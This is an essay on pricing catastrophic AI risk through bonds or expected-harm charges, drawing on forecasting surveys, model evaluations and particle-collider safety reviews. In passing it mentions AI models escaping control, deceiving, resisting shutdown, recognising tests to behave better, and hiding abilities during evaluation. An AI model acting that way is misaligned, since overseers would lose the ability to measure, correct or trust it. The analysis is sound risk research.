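The value of a dollar depends on what other people can supply in exchange for it. After Hurricane Katrina, money from insurers and the government brought builders, timber and food to New Orleans because the rest of the United States could still supply them. The damage equaled only about 1 percent of that year's national output. If a disaster struck every producer at once, the same payments would buy much less.

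Suppose a catastrophe cuts world output from $126 trillion a year to $63 trillion, measured at the old prices. People who still have incomes want to spend $63 trillion, and a compensation fund gives victims another $63 trillion. That puts $126 trillion of spending against $63 trillion of goods, so prices double. The victims can buy half of what is produced, and everyone else has to live on the other half.

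A larger fund would only change how the remaining goods are divided. If it paid out $126 trillion, prices would triple and victims would get two-thirds of the goods, worth $42 trillion at the old prices. No payout could give victims more than $63 trillion worth, because the other half of output would be gone. Compensation can still be fair after such a disaster, since it moves goods to the people who lost most, but it doesn't undo the loss as it would after a house fire.

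The fund's own investments have the same limit. A government bond is a claim on future taxes, and a share is a claim on a company's future profits. If a fund held $100 trillion in bonds and shares before the catastrophe, most of its value afterwards would depend on taxpayers and companies with less money to pay. Holding cash would protect the fund from falling market prices, but the cash would buy less food as food prices rose.

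Even a much smaller disaster can cost more in lost output than in damaged property. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years if frightened insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped using AI. A $100 billion bond could pay for the direct damage, but output would still fall if insurers withdrew cover.

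Trout and colleagues write that no institution can insure against extinction, the most extreme case, and a larger surplus or a richer state would not change that.

Money is more useful if someone spends it before a catastrophe, while factories and laboratories are still working. An $82 billion fee could pay for safety research and inspections today. It could also buy things that survivors could use even if every bank had failed and money was useless, such as vaccines, stored food, spare transformers and the refuges that Shulman and Thornley propose.

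## Whether the probability can be known well enough to set a bond

Under the expected-harm rule, a tenfold error in the probability makes the charge ten times too large or too small. If an AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction, the right charge is $820 billion. But if the authority believes the chance is 1 in a million, the developer pays only $82 billion. The developer also has too little reason to be careful, because halving the true risk saves it only $41 billion, though the reduction is worth $410 billion to society.

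### What people have estimated

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. About half were experts, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In the AI results, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate. For 2030, it was 200 times the superforecasters' estimate.

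*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median was 5 percent. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so some respondents may have expected humanity to survive but lose control.

Individuals disagree much more. Growiec and Prettner list estimates from below 0.01 percent (Yann LeCun, an AI researcher) to above 95 percent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI). Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds two recent estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

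The table multiplies some of these estimates by the reference sum of $82 quadrillion.

| Estimate | Chance | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.0001% | $82 billion |
| AI experts, by 2030 | 0.02% | $16.4 trillion |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | $312 trillion |
| AI experts, by 2100 | 3% | $2.5 quadrillion |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | $4.1 quadrillion |
| AI researchers in 2023, mean | 16.2% | $13.3 quadrillion |
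| LeCun | below 0.01% | below $8.2 trillion |
| Irving | about 50% | $41 quadrillion |
| Yudkowsky | above 95% | above $78 quadrillion |

Only the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 clearly gives a charge that a developer might be able to pay.

The superforecasters' low estimates now look doubtful, because they seem to depend partly on the expectation that AI will progress slowly. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate for 2100 rose from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they assumed that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did equally well overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress.

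In May and June 2026, a newer panel of experts estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The estimates again depended on the speed of AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives medians of 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. At $10 million per life, such a catastrophe would do at least $8.2 quadrillion of harm, so the charge would be at least $164 trillion under slow progress and $820 trillion under rapid progress.

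The wording of the question can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A difference that large would reduce a $4.1 quadrillion charge to about $4 billion. In the comments on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a staff member guessed that experts and superforecasters were less susceptible, but the tournament had not tested this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

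### The risk from one system

All these estimates cover AI as a whole, but a bond has to cover a single model, release or task. Suppose AI has a 3 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and developers release 1,000 advanced models before then. If the risk were split equally, each model would carry about a 1 in 33,000 chance of causing extinction and a charge of $2.5 trillion. But a few very capable models might account for nearly all of the risk, in which case equal charges would be too high for most developers and too low for the developers of those few models.

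Averages are even less useful for single tasks. If a model carries a one-in-a-million yearly risk and performs 10 billion tasks a year, the bond averages $8.20 per task. A bond of that size is far too large for a task like sorting an invoice, and far too small for one like designing a virus.

The authority also has to decide what would happen without the system. Suppose two developers plan to release models with the same hidden flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that the flaw causes extinction, whether one model or both are released. Each developer can truthfully argue that holding back its own model would not reduce the risk. If the authority charges only for the risk each model adds, it collects nothing from either. Splitting the shared risk between them would be better, and each developer would then owe $410 trillion.

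People who agree about AI as a whole may still disagree about a system that already exists. Growiec and Prettner divide the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment into four probabilities:

P = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

- p₁ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than humans arrives.
- p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes over the most important decisions.
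- p₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals can't correct them when circumstances change.

Setting all four probabilities to 50 percent gives a risk of about 19 percent. Setting them to 100, 30, 30 and 50 percent gives about 20 percent. Once the AI has arrived, p₁ is 100 percent for everyone, so the first estimate doubles to about 38 percent while the second stays the same. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

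### Building an estimate from tests

Weil would estimate the risk of a single system from model evaluations, which are tests of what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluators would list the pathways by which the system might cause a catastrophe. For each pathway, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. Multiplying the two probabilities by the size of the harm gives the expected harm from that pathway.

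The table shows two invented pathways for one model.

| Pathway | Chance it is capable | Chance it acts if capable | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | $1 quadrillion | $10 billion |
| Escapes human control and kills everyone | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $82 quadrillion | $82 billion |

The total of $92 billion is a lower bound because it leaves out pathways nobody thought to test. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that the model causes extinction in some unforeseen way, the true expected harm is $912 billion. Weil suggests also looking at more general warning signs, such as deception and resistance to being shut down, but those are hard to turn into a probability.

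Even the tested pathways can be hard to measure. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

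### When the argument itself may be wrong

Instead of running millions of trials, a developer might offer a theoretical argument that a catastrophe is nearly impossible. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why one such argument rarely justifies a tiny probability. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

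P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. At the reference sum, the charge rises from $82 million to $82 billion. The medical research that would save 10,000 lives would still be worth doing, but its $100 billion benefit would exceed the charge by only $18 billion.

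A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The mistake can be in the theory, its application, or the arithmetic. In 1954, an American nuclear bomb exploded with 15 megatons of force instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

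The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate. If it is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the charge in the example becomes $820 billion.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If it also gives a risk of one in a billion and has the same chance of a flaw, both arguments are flawed in only one case in a million. The risk is then about two in a billion, and the charge is $164 million. But safety tests by one company on one model often share assumptions, so one wrong assumption may invalidate several tests.

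Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning might be flawed. But even if there were a 90 percent chance that people should take the report at face value, the combined risk would be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The correction for hidden flaws in a risk estimate hardly matters to someone who puts the risk at 10 percent. But developers can afford an expected-harm charge only when the risk is small, and a hidden flaw can make an estimate of a small risk wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

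### The collider reviews

Before the collider on Long Island opened, physicists considered whether it might produce dangerous strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* concluded from theory that this was extremely unlikely. The reviewers also used the Moon's survival to set upper limits on the risk, since cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years.

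Kent gives the reviewers' revised limits on the probability for ten years of operation, which range from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on how strangelets behave. At the reference sum, these limits give charges of $820 billion and $1.6 million. The reviewers used the same evidence for both limits and changed only their assumptions.

Their first version described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such reassurances after Kent criticised them, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understands that the US government had by then approved the experiments, partly because of the original arguments, and knows of no attempt to obtain a new approval.

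The physicists who put the limit at 1 in 50 million over ten years also said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent points out that over that period, this limit would allow a high probability of destroying the Earth.

The true risk may be far below the upper limit, and Kent agrees that it is zero if current theory is right. Kent would still ask whether people would proceed if the risk were as high as the limit. If they wouldn't, Kent would not accept the limit alone as reassurance. That is a sensible test for whether to permit an experiment, but basing a charge on the limit could mean charging $820 billion for a harmless one. The charge would at least give the physicists a reason to pay for research, which Kent thinks could have lowered the limits a great deal.

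The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed a flaw in the safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, the researchers put the risk below one in a trillion a year, or less than $82,000 a year at the reference sum. The correction gave no reason to think the collider was dangerous.

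*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) also relied on cosmic rays to assess the larger collider near Geneva, since some of them strike the Earth and stars with more energy than the collider produces. A separate analysis of black holes used several arguments. Tiny black holes should evaporate. Any that lasted should keep an electric charge, in which case natural ones would already have done the same damage. Even if both arguments failed, dangerous black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues thought the arguments together were much stronger than any one of them, but wanted further work on the chance that all of them were wrong.

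*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on both analyses, once spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. The article objects that when an estimate is this small, the chance that it is wrong is far larger than the estimate itself.

### Who chooses the number

Sometimes a probability has no calculation behind it. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above 3 in a million, and that calculations put it slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the surviving analysis that could have produced such a figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up. A probability of 3 in a million would mean a charge of $246 billion at the reference sum.

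A bond would give people a financial reason to choose a convenient probability. A developer that persuades the authority to accept 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000 saves $738 billion. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI and xAI have given estimates similar to Amodei's 10 to 25 percent. Those statements didn't commit any of the companies to pay anything, and the estimates would probably fall if a charge depended on them.

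Insurers can justify higher premiums with a high estimate of the probability, but they may lose customers to a rival with a lower one. They also have little reason to study losses far larger than their own capital. Jurors have no money at stake, but they hear from plaintiffs who gain from a high figure and developers who gain from a low one. A regulator may exaggerate a danger to avoid blame for a disaster, or play it down to protect an industry the government wants to encourage.

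Kent wants experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge its risk, and governments to agree on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment. Setting limits early would also help with AI, since governments can agree more easily before anyone knows whose product a limit will stop.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout would pay the experts behind the government's fee with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The main part of the payment depends on the score

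score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a point is worth $10,000 and experts answer a question about one model as follows.

| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 30% | 0.69 | $6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60% | 50% | −0.18 | −$1,800 |
| 1 in 10 million | 25% | 20% | −0.22 | −$2,200 |

A second score rewards accurate predictions of the share of experts who give each answer. Experts can expect to score best by answering honestly, because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. An expert who has found evidence of danger expects more colleagues to have found it than the group as a whole predicts, so the expert's honest answer seems the most likely to be more common than the group predicted.

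The reward is small compared with what a developer could save by lying. Trout therefore suggests much larger payments and a panel made up mostly of independent experts. The proposal would also bar participants from running their own surveys just beforehand, because answers based on a recent poll would reveal little new information. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The method rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still all make the same mistake. The government would also have to combine their answers, and the charge depends on how it does so. In the example, the median answer of 1 in 100,000 gives a charge of $820 billion, while the average probability of about 1 in 3,300 gives a charge of $25 trillion.

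The 2022 tournament used a related method, scoring long-range forecasts by how well people predicted what others would say. The best scorers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for AI experts overall, but that top group had only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests this might be because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together, so a high score may partly reflect how well they know one another.

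### Making do with rough estimates

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough probabilities are unavoidable in managing risk. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on, and doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to act on a rough estimate, but the size of a bond depends on the estimate's exact value.

A rough estimate can still encourage a lot of safety work. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and the authority's estimate is always ten times too low. Halving the risk would then save the developer $4.1 billion instead of $41 billion. The developer would still pay $1 billion for a safeguard that halved the risk, but not $10 billion. However, the developer saves nothing unless the estimate falls when the system becomes safer.

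Weil's defence of imprecise juries depends on their overestimates and underestimates cancelling out in dollars, but errors by a factor of ten in either direction don't cancel. If juries are equally likely to set a charge that should be $82 billion at $8.2 billion or $820 billion, the average is about $414 billion, about five times the correct amount.

A legislature could avoid the need for a new probability estimate for every system by setting a fixed schedule of charges that rise with a model's capabilities, as Weil's insurance requirements would. It might charge $1 billion for a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus and $10 billion for one that can copy itself to other computers and resist deletion. The $10 billion charge would imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 8.2 million, so legislators would still be choosing a probability, but they would do so once and in public.

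The old nuclear fee schedule depended on a reactor's size and ignored its maintenance, so it did not reward care. A schedule for AI should therefore offer discounts for safeguards that outside testers have tried and failed to defeat. Developers might still train models to hide their abilities during tests. Even so, a schedule with discounts is better for now than case-by-case estimates, because experts disagree too much for charges based on those estimates to be precise.

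### Narrowing the spread

More discussion alone probably won't produce agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more promising plan, in which opponents agree in advance on nearer-term events that would change their minds. It also proposes research on better ways to ask about tiny probabilities, which people tend to treat as zero until asked to consider them, and then overestimate. Researchers could start by asking the same experts for both odds and percentages.

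Smaller accidents will provide some evidence. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such events turn out to be much rarer or more common than forecasters expect, their estimates for larger disasters will deserve less trust. The evidence will be weaker if the largest disasters have different causes from the smaller ones.

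Surveys would be most useful for setting bonds if they covered one named model and a specific plan for releasing it. Experts could estimate the probability before and after two separate teams had looked for flaws in the developer's safety case. Suppose their first estimates ranged from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, which would put the charge between $8.2 billion and $8.2 trillion. If the teams' work lowered the highest estimate to 1 in a million, the charge would be at most $82 billion, which the largest developers could pay.
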